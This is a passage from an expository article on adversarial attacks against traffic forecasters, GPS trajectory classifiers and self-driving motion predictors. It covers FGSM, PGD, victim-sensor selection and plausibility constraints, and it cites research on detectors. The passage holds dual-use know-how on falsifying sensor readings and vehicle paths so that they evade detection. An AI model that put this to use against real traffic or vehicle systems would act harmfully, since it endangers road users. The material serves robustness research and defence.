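# Adversarial examples for spatiotemporal data: how perturbed trajectories and traffic readings mislead deep learning predictors

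## Traffic and movement predictors, and how an adversarial example is made

Spatiotemporal data record where something was, or what happened at a place, at a series of times. Examples include speed readings from road sensors, the GPS log of a bus trip and the tracked positions of a car at a junction. Deep learning models (neural networks with many layers that learn from past data) use these records to forecast how fast traffic will move in half an hour or where the car ahead will be in three seconds, and to identify whether a traveller was on a bus or a bicycle.

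An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a trained model give a wrong output. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, and the limit on it is the perturbation budget. Researchers first found such inputs for image classifiers, where changes too faint to see can change the predicted label. Traffic and movement models have the same weakness, but their inputs come from roads and moving vehicles, which restricts what an attacker can plausibly alter.

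### Three kinds of input

A traffic forecaster predicts future speeds or flows at many road sensors from their recent readings. Its input is a table with one row per sensor and one column per time step, and a graph showing which sensors are close to one another by road. *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) tests its forecaster on two datasets that later attack studies reuse. METR-LA holds speeds from 207 loop detectors on highways in Los Angeles County, from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY covers 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, from January to May 2017. Both give one value per sensor every five minutes, so an hour of METR-LA is a table of 207 × 12 = 2,484 numbers. The output is a second table of predicted speeds at the same sensors over the next hour.

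Many services depend on such tables. *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) lists map applications that choose routes and estimate arrival times, ride-hailing companies that dispatch and reposition cars, connected vehicles that plan around congestion, and control centres that manage a city's traffic.

A GPS trajectory is a time-ordered list of one traveller's or vehicle's recorded positions, usually covering a whole trip. A phone that logs its position every five seconds during a twenty-minute bus ride produces 240 entries, each with a latitude, a longitude and a time. One common type of model predicts the mode of travel from a trajectory. In *Semi-Supervised Deep Learning Approach for Transportation Mode Identification Using GPS Trajectory Data*, Dabiri, Lu and colleagues first cut a trip into segments with a single mode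 each and then classify the segments. Travel demand analysts and transport planners use the results. Other models estimate how long a trip will take, or decide whether a given driver produced the trajectory, which interests insurers and ride-sharing companies.

A motion predictor works on a much shorter timescale, using the recent positions of a vehicle or pedestrian to predict its next few seconds of movement. A self-driving car runs the predictor repeatedly for everything moving nearby, and its planning software uses the predicted paths to decide whether to brake, yield or carry on. Two datasets recur here. *nuScenes* (2019) contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from dense traffic in Boston and Singapore, annotated twice a second. Apolloscape, which *TrafficPredict* (2018) introduced, contains around 1,000 km of paths taken by different kinds of road users on city streets. *SCOUT* (2021)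 gives Apolloscape's size as 53 minutes of training data and 50 minutes of test data from Beijing rush hours, also at two frames a second.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) use four past positions (two seconds) to predict twelve future ones (six seconds) on nuScenes, and six past positions to predict six future ones on Apolloscape. One car's history on nuScenes is therefore eight numbers, four pairs of coordinates, although some models also use its heading, the surrounding road users or a map. An attacker has far fewer numbers to change than in a traffic table, and each one matters more.

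### Why one false reading spreads

Traffic on a highway resembles traffic further along the same carriageway. It may look nothing like traffic a few metres away in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues therefore measure closeness between sensors along the road and give each pair a weight:

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ if } d_{ij} \le \kappa, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

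Here $d_{ij}$ is the road distance from sensor $i$ to sensor $j$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances, and $\kappa$ is a cut-off beyond which there is no link.

The forecaster then averages along the links. If each row of $W$ is rescaled to add up to one, the result is a matrix $P$, and multiplying the readings by $P$ replaces every sensor's value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours'. A second multiplication brings in the neighbours of the neighbours. Li and colleagues call their operation a diffusion convolution. It adds up the successive averages with learned weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

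$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(\theta_k P^k X + \theta'_k \tilde{P}^k X\right)$$

$X$ stands for the readings, and $\tilde{P}$ is the counterpart of $P$ with the links reversed, so the forecast can use both upstream and downstream traffic. With their setting of $K = 3$, the sum includes a sensor's own reading and those of sensors up to two links away.

An invented example shows how this averaging spreads a false reading. Sensors A, B and C stand in a row. Each has weight 1 on itself and 0.5 on each adjacent sensor, and A and C are too far apart to be linked. A's reading is 20 km/h too low. After one round of averaging, the value at B is 5 km/h too low and the value at C is still correct. After two rounds, the value at C is about 1.7 km/h too low, although only A's reading was changed. The learned weights can then shrink or enlarge these errors.

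A false reading can also spread as the model processes data over time. The model steps through the columns of the table one by one, using a gated recurrent unit to keep a running summary for every sensor. At each step it combines the new readings with the old summary, and Li and colleagues put the diffusion convolution inside that step. The summaries therefore mix along the road again with every five minutes of data, so an early false reading can travel more than two links by the time the forecast begins. The model also forecasts one step at a time, using its prediction for five minutes ahead as an input for ten minutes ahead, so an error in the first carries into the second.

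The spatial mixing that spreads false readings also makes the forecasts more accurate. When Li and colleagues cut the links between sensors, so that each sensor's forecast used only its own history, the error on held-out data was much higher. Other graph forecasters mix readings in simpler ways. In the graph convolution that Zhu and colleagues describe, each layer mixes only direct neighbours, so a false value moves one link further with each layer. They find strong effects at the neighbours of an altered sensor and weaker ones two links out. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) reports that neighbouring sensors lost up to about 47% of their forecast accuracy in a demonstration on Bay Area data.

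### Measuring a wrong answer

An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but nearly all forecasts are slightly wrong, such as a predicted speed of 57 km/h when the true speed turns out to be 59. *DTP-Attack* (2026) notes that motion predictors output continuous coordinates instead of class probabilities, which makes it harder to define what an attack should achieve. Most studies settle for making an average error as large as possible.

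For traffic the usual measure is the mean absolute error, or MAE. Over $n$ forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ with true values $y_i$,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

The model of Li and colleagues has an MAE of 2.77 on METR-LA for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and 3.60 for an hour ahead, in the dataset's speed units. On PEMS-BAY the figures are 1.38 and 2.07. They also tested the average speed at the same time of the week over previous weeks, which has an MAE of 4.16 on METR-LA and 2.88 on PEMS-BAY at every horizon. This average is a useful baseline for judging attacks because it doesn't use today's readings, so falsifying them today can't affect it. If an attack raises a neural forecaster's MAE above 4.16 on the same METR-LA data, the operator would have done better with the average.

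For motion predictors there are two standard distances. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the predicted steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. With $p_t$ the predicted position, $s_t$ the actual one and $L$ the number of steps,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \lVert p_t - s_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert p_L - s_L \rVert$$

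A predicted path that is off by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres at four successive steps has an ADE of 1.25 metres and an FDE of 2.0 metres. Neither number gives the direction of the error. An error of two metres ahead in the same lane gets the same score as an error of two metres sideways into the next lane, so Zhang and colleagues add separate measures for each direction.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

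Training adjusts a model's settings so that its error on known data becomes small. An attack leaves the settings alone and adjusts the input so that the error becomes large. In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$x^{*} \in \arg\max_{x'} \, L(x', y; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the original input, $y$ the true outcome, $\theta$ the settings of the trained model, $L$ the error and $\varepsilon$ the budget. The subscript $p$ fixes how to measure the size of the change. With $p = \infty$ the limit applies to the largest change in any single number, and with $p = 2$ to the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs.

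Without a limit on changes to the data, an attack would be trivial, since random speeds ruin any forecast. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the attacker's power by the set of permitted changes. For images, they choose this set so that the altered picture still looks like the original. Traffic needs a second limit, because an attacker can hardly tamper with every detector in a city. Liu and colleagues limit both the number of victim nodes (the sensors or road segments whose readings the attacker alters) and the size of the change at each. They leave the road graph unchanged.

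The quickest way to an approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the error grows as each input value rises. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate. The attacker changes every value by the full budget, up if its rate is positive and down if it is negative. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) explains that this is the exact solution if the error is linear near $x$, and an approximation otherwise. Computing the gradient takes little extra work because the software that trains a network already includes a routine for it.

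### FGSM by hand

A hypothetical linear predictor forecasts the speed at one sensor five minutes from now using three readings: the current speed at that sensor, the speed there five minutes ago, and the current speed at the next sensor downstream.

$$\hat{y} = 0.9\,x_1 - 0.3\,x_2 + 0.4\,x_3$$

The negative weight lets the predictor follow a trend. If the earlier speed was higher, traffic is slowing, and the forecast is lower. For readings of 60, 62 and 55 km/h, the forecast is 54 − 18.6 + 22 = 57.4 km/h. If the true speed turns out to be 59 km/h, the forecast is 1.6 km/h too low.

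The squared error is $L = (\hat{y} - y)^2$, so its gradient with respect to the readings is $2(\hat{y} - y)$ times the weights, or −3.2 × (0.9, −0.3, 0.4) = (−2.88, 0.96, −1.28). The attacker can change each reading by at most 3 km/h.

| Reading | Weight | Original | Sign of gradient | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current speed | 0.9 | 60 | − | 57 |
| Speed five minutes ago | −0.3 | 62 | + | 65 |
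| Current speed downstream | 0.4 | 55 | − | 52 |

The new forecast is 51.3 − 19.5 + 20.8 = 52.6 km/h. No reading moved by more than 3 km/h, yet the forecast fell by 4.8 km/h and its error rose from 1.6 to 6.4 km/h. The attacker faked a slowdown by making past traffic look faster and present traffic look slower. Lowering all three readings by 3 km/h would have lowered the forecast by only 3 km/h, because lowering the reading with the negative weight raises the forecast.

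No other change within the budget shifts a linear predictor's output more. The shift equals the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, here 3 × 1.6. Goodfellow and colleagues use this sum to explain adversarial examples. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$, so tiny changes add up to a large one when the input is long. If a linear predictor had an average absolute weight of just 0.005 on each of the 2,484 numbers in an hour of METR-LA, changes of 3 km/h would move its forecast by 37 km/h. The attacker would need to control all 207 sensors to do this, which is why the cap on victim nodes matters so much.

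Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the single step to work. The step still works on recent motion predictors. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), FGSM adds roughly 1.0 to 1.5 metres to the ADE and 1.8 to 2.9 metres to the FDE.

### From one step to many

In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, and a direction that looked best at the start may be poor halfway along. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

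$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y; \theta)\right)\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any input outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one. The word "descent" comes from training, which lowers the error, although the attack raises it. In the example above, steps of 1 km/h raise the error from 1.6 to 3.2, then 4.8, then 6.4. A fourth step would take the readings to 56, 66 and 51, so the projection returns them to 57, 65 and 52. The extra steps usually improve on FGSM when the predictor is nonlinear, but not when it is linear.

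PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even when a better point exists elsewhere in the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final errors were very close together, and they concluded that attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better. PGD has since become the default attack, including in traffic research. However, the evidence that it is close to optimal comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, with a limit on how much each pixel could change. Choosing which ten of several hundred sensors to falsify is a different problem, which PGD alone does not solve.

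### What the attacker knows

The hand calculation used the predictor's weights and the true future speed of 59 km/h. A white-box attacker knows both the model and the true labels, a grey-box attacker knows the model but not the labels, and a black-box attacker can only query the model or imitate it.

Grey-box access rarely comes up with images, because anyone can see what the picture shows. It is the natural case in forecasting, where the label is the next hour's traffic and is still unknown at the time of the attack. Liu and colleagues therefore count practical attacks on forecasters as mainly grey-box. The attacker uses a surrogate label, an estimate of the future traffic, and a bad estimate can weaken the attack considerably. Suppose the attacker in the example guesses a future speed of 56 instead of 59. The forecast of 57.4 now seems too high, so all the signs flip and the attacker pushes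 it up to 62.2. Against the true speed, that is an error of 3.2, half the error the white-box attacker produced. White-box results on traffic data are therefore best read as a worst case, useful for testing a model and for training it to resist attacks.

A black-box attacker can't compute the target model's gradient, but can train a surrogate model and compute a perturbation on that, which may also mislead the target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that perturbations can transfer in this way, even between networks trained on different data. Among their classifiers for handwritten digits, images altered to mislead one model also misled another in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair.

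### Altering inputs or corrupting training data

All of these attacks feed false inputs to a model that is already trained and in use, and that performs well on unaltered data. Zhu and colleagues call this evasion and contrast it with poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. A poisoned forecaster can go wrong even on unaltered readings, whereas a forecaster under an evasion attack recovers once the false readings have left its input window.

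The distinction between test-time attacks and poisoning is less clear for traffic forecasters. Liu and colleagues mention that operators often update them as new data arrive, for instance every hour. If nobody filters out the falsified readings, they could end up in the next round of training and poison the model without further effort from the attacker. The attacks in the following sections are all test-time attacks, and their reported damage does not include any such later effect.

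### From images to roads

Szegedy and colleagues published the first adversarial images, and coined the term, in December 2013. FGSM followed a year later, and the PGD study in 2017. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2020) were among the first to construct adversarial examples for spatiotemporal data, in *Security of Mobile Multimedia Data*. *The Security of Internet of Vehicles Network*, by Qiu, Chen and largely the same group, describes attacks on travel-mode classifiers. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to graph-based traffic forecasters in 2021, and Liu and colleagues added the grey-box version in 2022. Also in 2022, Zhang and colleagues published what they describe as the first attack on motion prediction for self-driving cars under real-world constraints. They limited speed and acceleration so that a real car could drive the altered path.

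## What makes a perturbed trajectory or traffic sequence plausible

An altered photograph works for an attacker if a person looking at it notices nothing odd. Few people look at raw traffic readings or vehicle positions, but software can check the numbers against one another, and most of the combinations that an unrestricted attack produces could not occur with real roads and vehicles. Zhang and colleagues call this plausibility requirement naturalness. In their attack on motion predictors, it means that a real car must be able to drive the altered path and that the path must look like normal driving.

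| Input | What the attacker may change | What "small" means | Rules the result must obey | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Pixel values | A few brightness levels per pixel, or few pixels | The picture still shows the same thing | A person looking at it |
| Text | Characters or words | Few replacements | Spelling, grammar, unchanged meaning | A reader or a spelling checker |
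| Traffic readings | Speeds or flows at the victim nodes | A few km/h or vehicles per reading, at few sensors | Values the sensor can report, in line with nearby sensors and earlier readings | Data-quality checks, or a detector that compares neighbours |
| GPS trajectory | Positions, sometimes times | Some metres per point, at few points | Each point on a road and reachable from the last one in time | Map matching (assigning positions to road segments), or a speed check |
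| Vehicle motion | Recent positions of one vehicle | Less than the spare width of a lane | Limits on speed, acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) | A filter in the observing car, or the attacker's failure to drive the path |

Speeds and coordinates vary continuously, as pixel values do, so an attacker can perturb them with gradient steps. Words are discrete, so an attacker instead swaps one for another that leaves the meaning intact. But speeds and coordinates also have to fit the values before them, much as words in a sentence do, because a position that is possible on its own may be impossible straight after the previous one.

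### Units, neighbours and roads

A budget of eight brightness levels out of 256 limits how visible a change to an image is, while a budget in metres for a trajectory can have a physical justification. Zhang and colleagues allow each position to move by up to 1 metre because the lanes in their data are about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.7 metres, which leaves 1 metre free on each side of a centred car. Speed readings have no such natural limit. A fixed budget of 10 km/h would allow a reading of 100 km/h to fall to 90 km/h, which is unremarkable, but it would also allow a reading of 5 km/h to fall below zero, which is impossible.

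Successive readings also have to fit together. In the FGSM example worked by hand earlier, the true speed fell from 62 to 60 km/h in five minutes and the altered speed from 65 to 57. One such drop would attract no attention. Over twelve readings, though, the gradient can change sign many times, and the altered series becomes a sawtooth unlike real traffic. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, measures this roughness as

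$$R_{\text{tm}} = \sum_{i,t} \left| Z_{i,t} - 2Z_{i,t-1} + Z_{i,t-2} \right|$$

where $Z_{i,t}$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at step $t$. The sum is zero for a speed that stays constant or changes steadily. If traffic moves at a constant 60 km/h and the attacker raises one reading in the middle of the hour by 3 km/h, the sum is 3 + 6 + 3 = 12. If the attacker raises all twelve readings by 3 km/h, it is zero. The largest change to any value is 3 km/h in both cases, so an image-style budget can't tell them apart. A second term in the same paper adds up the gaps between each sensor's reading and the average of its neighbours.

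GPS trajectories also have to fit the map. In *ST-iFGSM*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues attack models that identify a taxi driver from a trajectory. They say plain FGSM suits such data badly because it is likely to put points off the road and because changing the recorded times produces obvious jumps. For example, a taxi that logs its position every 40 seconds and covers 400 metres between two records is travelling at 36 km/h. If the attacker moves the second timestamp 30 seconds earlier, the taxi appears to have covered that distance in 10 seconds, at 144 km/h. Hu and colleagues therefore leave the times alone, cap how far each point may move and change as few points as they can. A point can still land off the road despite the cap, since a building may be closer than the next street.

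### No label to flip, and a future that may change

Driver identification is a classification task, so an attacker can use the change in predicted class to decide when to stop. Hu and colleagues first mislead the model, then restore the altered points that contribute least, and keep the last version that still produces a wrong answer. Forecasting has no classes, so researchers have to decide how large an error matters. For motion predictors, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at an average deviation of half a lane width, about 1.85 metres, because the predicted path then probably ends in a different lane.

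A perturbation is also more likely to change the correct answer in spatiotemporal prediction than in image classification. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Falsifying a road sensor's reports also does not change the traffic itself, at least until drivers react to the wrong forecast. But if the attacker actually drives the altered path, the future recorded in the dataset may no longer be possible.

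Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) describe a car about to turn left across the path of a self-driving car. The attacker perturbs the car's past positions until the predictor no longer predicts a turn. This may also make the turn impossible, for instance because the car is now going too fast. The prediction is then correct, but comparing it with the recorded left turn would show a large error. Schumann and colleagues avoid this by altering the future path along with the past one and keeping both close to the recorded manoeuvre.

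### One reading in many windows

A traffic forecaster that runs every five minutes on the last hour of data uses each reading twelve times. The 8:00 reading is the newest value in one input window and the oldest in the window that ends at 8:55. An attack that perturbs each window separately can make the 8:00 speed too low in one window and too high in the next.

The linear predictor from the FGSM example has this conflict. Its weights are 0.9 on the sensor's current speed, −0.3 on its speed five minutes ago and 0.4 on the current speed at the next sensor downstream. To lower the 8:00 forecast, the attacker lowers both sensors' 8:00 readings by 3 km/h. At 8:05, the first sensor's 8:00 reading gets the negative weight, so the attacker would now want it to be 3 km/h too high, but the sensor has already sent it. An attacker who wants every forecast to be too low can do no better in the long run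 than report all speeds 3 km/h too low, which lowers each forecast by 3 km/h instead of 4.8. If the attacker instead switched between readings that were too high and too low, each forecast would still shift by 4.8 km/h, but alternately up and down, and the data would show a sawtooth pattern.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) turns the requirement into an equation:

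$$\delta_{n,l+1} = \delta_{n+1,l} = p_{n+l}$$

Here $\delta_{n,l}$ is the change to the $l$-th reading in window $n$, and $p$ is the single change applied to the reading at that moment in every window that contains it.

*Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models* (Ali, Butt and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fact to detect attacks. Its check stores past inputs, subtracts the parts that should be identical, and treats any difference as tampering. On counts of people moving between the grid squares of a city, the check caught every input produced by FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD. Adding the same perturbation at every time step always passes the check, but the perturbation can also vary from one moment to the next, as long as the change to each moment stays the same in every input that includes it.

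The check catches attackers who rewrite whole windows as the data enters the model. It can't catch a tampered sensor that sends each false reading once, because the stored record is then consistent. However, an attacker using such a sensor has to choose each false value before knowing the readings that will follow.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack becomes when several predictions share one perturbation. On the Apolloscape data, an attack on a single prediction raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 239%, but one altered path used against six successive predictions over three seconds raised it by 142%. Each prediction uses six past positions, so six separate attacks could set 36 positions freely, while the shared path contains only 11.

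### Why a limit on each coordinate fails

Let $p_{t-1}$, $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ be a car's positions along the road at three successive steps, $\Delta t$ seconds apart. The acceleration at the middle step is

$$a_t = \frac{p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

Moving only the middle position by a distance $d$ changes this acceleration by $2d/\Delta t^2$. A half-metre shift changes it by 4 m/s² if the data contain a position every 0.5 seconds, and by 100 m/s² if they contain one every 0.1 seconds. The first change corresponds to hard braking, and the second is about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Both sampling rates are within the range of 2 to 10 positions a second that most predictors use, according to Zhang and colleagues. The accelerations one step before and one step after change by half as much in the opposite direction, so moving the middle position forward makes a car appear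 to speed up, brake and speed up again.

A car can also drift half a metre sideways over two seconds, which takes only 0.5 m/s² if it accelerates sideways for the first second and slows its drift in the next. A cap of half a metre per coordinate permits both this drift and the jump of 100 m/s². A cap strict enough to exclude the jump would also exclude the drift, because at ten positions a second, moving a single position by more than 1 centimetre changes the acceleration by more than 2 m/s².

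Whether an acceleration of 4 m/s² is acceptable depends on the dataset used to set the limit. Zhang and colleagues set limits for each dataset at the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. For acceleration along the direction of travel, this gives 2.55 m/s² on nuScenes and 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape. A car at constant speed whose position jumps forward by half a metre for one step would exceed the nuScenes limit but not the Apolloscape one. A sideways jump of the same size would exceed both sideways limits, which are 0.94 m/s² on nuScenes and 1.9 m/s² on Apolloscape.

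Schumann and colleagues show that an attack that limits only displacement can mislead a predictor with physically implausible paths. They attacked Trajectron++, a widely used motion predictor, using 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, with ten positions a second. When they limited only the displacement, to 0.9 metres, the altered paths had mean accelerations of 36 to 56 m/s², compared with 0.51 m/s² in the original data. The paths also bent so sharply that a car would have needed a turning radius of less than 5 centimetres to follow them. The attack designed to increase the average displacement error (ADE) raised it from 0.115 to 4.0 metres.

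Schumann and colleagues then perturbed the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions. Mean accelerations stayed between about 1 and 2 m/s², and the ADE under attack fell to 1.0 metre, or 0.25 metres when the future path was also constrained. In this test of one predictor on one type of manoeuvre, most of the apparent increase in error came from motion that no car can perform. They add that simple filters on acceleration and steering would detect such paths.

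### Ways to enforce plausibility

Clipping, the simplest method, is a form of PGD's projection step that moves each value into its own permitted range, such as the speeds that a detector can report. It takes hardly any computation and weakens the attack only slightly, but it doesn't constrain the relations between values, so it doesn't remove the jump of 100 m/s².

Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the whole perturbation $\Delta$ by the largest factor $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for which $\theta\Delta$ meets every limit on speed, acceleration and jerk. The perturbation keeps its shape, but the point that most exceeds a limit determines how much every other point shrinks. If one point of an otherwise steady path requires an acceleration of 100 m/s² and the limit is 2 m/s², $\theta$ is at most 0.02, and a half-metre deviation anywhere on the path shrinks to a centimetre.

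Rescaling also depends on well-chosen limits. In the simulator test of Schumann and colleagues, the rescaled attack still produced mean accelerations above 36 m/s². They attribute this mainly to limits that cap the resulting acceleration but not its change from the original. Even those caps were very loose because the dataset contains several collisions.

A penalty discourages implausible changes without forbidding them. The attacker maximises the model's error minus a weight $\lambda$ times some measure of implausibility, such as the roughness term above. *Forecasting Fails* (2025), a study of attacks on weather models, combines a projection that confines the changes to a chosen region and chosen variables with penalties that keep them smooth and realistic.

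The penalty's weight is hard to set. If it is too low, the result looks fake, and if it is too high, the penalty outweighs the attack's objective. Ali and colleagues tried a weight of 10¹⁰ on a penalty for failing their checks and found that the attacker could no longer change the forecast considerably. They attribute this to contradictory gradients but give no figures. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that an attack will evade a detector. Zhang penalised roughness and disagreement with neighbours, yet a trained detector still flagged 62% to 100% of the attacks, while flagging none of the slowest quarter of genuine inputs.

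Some penalties do act as hard limits. Schumann and colleagues use $-\ln(d_{\max} - d)$, which grows without bound as the deviation $d$ approaches its maximum $d_{\max}$, so an attack that takes small enough steps never exceeds it.

The attacker can also search only among valid inputs. For cars, the attacker can perturb acceleration and steering, which determine the positions. For crowd counts, Ali and colleagues calculate false outflows from false inflows, so the two always match. This restriction weakens the attack. When nobody checked the inputs, theirs was the weakest of the four they compared, and PGD was the strongest. But their detector accepted more than 99.7% of the inputs from their attack and none from PGD. Once they adapted the other attacks to the detector too, their attack generally matched or beat them. An attacker may still be unable to produce some valid inputs. For example,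 someone who can only bring extra phones into a district can raise its count but not lower it.

When nobody can write down the rules for what is plausible, a model of normal data can replace them. Schumann and colleagues describe a method by Fan, Wang and Li that keeps altered paths similar to the originals by using a discriminator, the part of a generative adversarial network that learns to tell real examples from artificial ones. A path that resembles real ones can still be physically impossible, so the method needs a second step that finds the closest path a vehicle could drive. The attacker also needs enough normal data to train the discriminator.

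### The case against an image-style budget

Zhang argues that a cap on the change per value, as used for images, is the wrong constraint for road sensors. Someone who controls a detector can report any speed the hardware permits, but a reading that clashes with its surroundings reveals the attack. On this view, the cap is too loose because it allows incoherent readings, and too tight because it forbids a large but coherent fake slowdown.

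A model that withstands the first kind of change may still fail on the second. Zhang tested this with Graph WaveNet, a graph-based traffic forecaster, on the Bay Area data. An attack shaped like congestion raised its error on the targeted stretch of road to 41.1 mph. Adversarial training on attacks that capped the change to each value lowered the error only to 39.7 mph. The same kind of training helped another forecaster, STTN, much more, cutting its error from 40.2 to 20.4 mph. The congestion-shaped attack also had no cap on the size of its changes, so some of the extra damage may come from larger changes.

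The image-style budget is still useful as a stress test. It is easy to state and to repeat across models, and Zhang and colleagues keep an attack of this kind as a baseline. Because it covers every change up to a given size, if no change within the budget causes a serious error, then no plausible change of that size does either. This holds without any agreement on what counts as plausible, which is hard to settle because some genuine driving looks odd too. When they flagged paths with unusually variable acceleration, they caught 88% of the adversarial ones but also 27% of the normal ones.

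A failed stress test is harder to interpret. Schumann and colleagues point out that physically impossible paths lie far outside a predictor's training data, so a large error on them is weak evidence of how it behaves on the road. To show a practical weakness, a tester has to repeat the attack with physical limits in place.

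## Traffic sensor networks: choosing which sensors to falsify and by how much

An attacker who can falsify 32 of the 325 sensors in PEMS-BAY has about 10⁴⁴ sets to choose from, far too many to try. Because PGD has no step for selecting sensors, Liu and colleagues first rank the sensors by how strongly the forecast error responds to their readings, then run PGD on only the highest-ranked ones. *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution* (2025) defines its attacks in nearly the same way as their 2022 formulation.

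Two limits apply to the altered readings at each time $t$:

$$\lVert S_t \rVert_0 \le \eta, \qquad \lVert (X'_t - X_t)\cdot S_t \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

$X_t$ holds the true readings of all $n$ sensors and $X'_t$ the altered ones. $S_t$ is an $n \times n$ diagonal matrix whose $i$-th diagonal entry is 1 if sensor $i$ is a victim node and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the changes by $S_t$ therefore keeps those at the victims and sets the rest to zero. $\lVert S_t \rVert_0$ is the number of ones in $S_t$, so $\eta$ is the maximum number of victims. The perturbation budget is $\varepsilon$. Because $S_t$ depends on $t$, the attacker may falsify different sensors at different times.

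### Filling in the missing data

An attack has to be ready when the newest readings arrive, so Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have them yet and estimates them from the earlier ones:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{H}}_t = g_\varphi(\mathcal{H}_{t-1})$$

$\mathcal{H}$ stands for the readings and the road graph, the tilde marks an estimate, and $g_\varphi$ is a forecasting function with parameters $\varphi$. Liu and colleagues take these parameters from the forecaster under attack, so the attacker in effect runs the target model one step ahead.

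The future traffic is missing too, and a surrogate label replaces it:

$$\tilde{Y} = g_\phi(\mathcal{H}) + \delta$$

Without a time subscript, $\mathcal{H}$ covers the last 12 five-minute steps and $\tilde{Y}$ the next 12, so the forecaster uses an hour of traffic data to predict the next hour. The settings $\phi$ again come from the target model. The last term, $\delta$, is random noise between $-\varepsilon/10$ and $\varepsilon/10$ that Liu and colleagues add to vary the attack's direction.

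The noise also gives PGD a direction in which to push the forecast, because it makes the forecast look slightly too high or too low. Without the noise, the surrogate label would nearly equal the model's own forecast, so the apparent error would be close to zero, and so would the gradient of the squared error.

All of this assumes that the attacker can see every sensor's readings, including those from sensors the attacker doesn't control. Zhang (2026) drops this assumption. An attacker who sees only some sensors must first reconstruct the missing readings. When few sensors are visible, the quality of that reconstruction limits the attack more than access to the model does.

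### From gradients to a ranking

The attacker next measures how much the apparent error changes with each reading, averages over a batch of input windows, and turns the result into one score per sensor:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^{\gamma}\left(\frac{\partial L\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{\mathcal{H}}),\, \tilde{Y}\big)}{\partial X'}\right)_j, \qquad M_t = \lVert \text{ReLU}(D_t) \rVert_2$$

Here $f_{\theta^*}$ is the trained forecaster with settings $\theta^*$, $L$ is the error, $j$ numbers the windows in the batch, and $\gamma$ is the batch size. $X'$ holds readings that a preliminary run of PGD has already altered at every sensor. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The norm combines the remaining gradients of each sensor's readings into that sensor's saliency, its entry in $M_t$. The $k$ sensors with the highest saliency become the victims:

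$$s_{(i,i),t} = 1 \text{ if } v_i \in \text{Top}(M_t, k), \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $v_i$ is sensor $i$ and $s_{(i,i),t}$ is its entry on the diagonal of $S_t$.

Two features of this score are open to criticism. ReLU discards negative gradients, so a sensor scores zero if the error grows only when its readings fall, even though an attacker could lower the readings as easily as raise them. Averaging over a batch also makes the ranking less specific to any one moment. The experiments use batches of 64, and 64 consecutive five-minute windows span more than five hours. Liu and colleagues find that the attack weakens if the batch is too large, and they suspect that the average becomes too smooth.

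### PGD on the chosen sensors

The second step is PGD with the victim matrix added:

$$X'^{(i)} = \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\left(X'^{(i-1)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla L\big(f_{\theta^*}(\mathcal{H}'^{(i-1)}),\, \tilde{Y}\big)\cdot S_t\right)\right)$$

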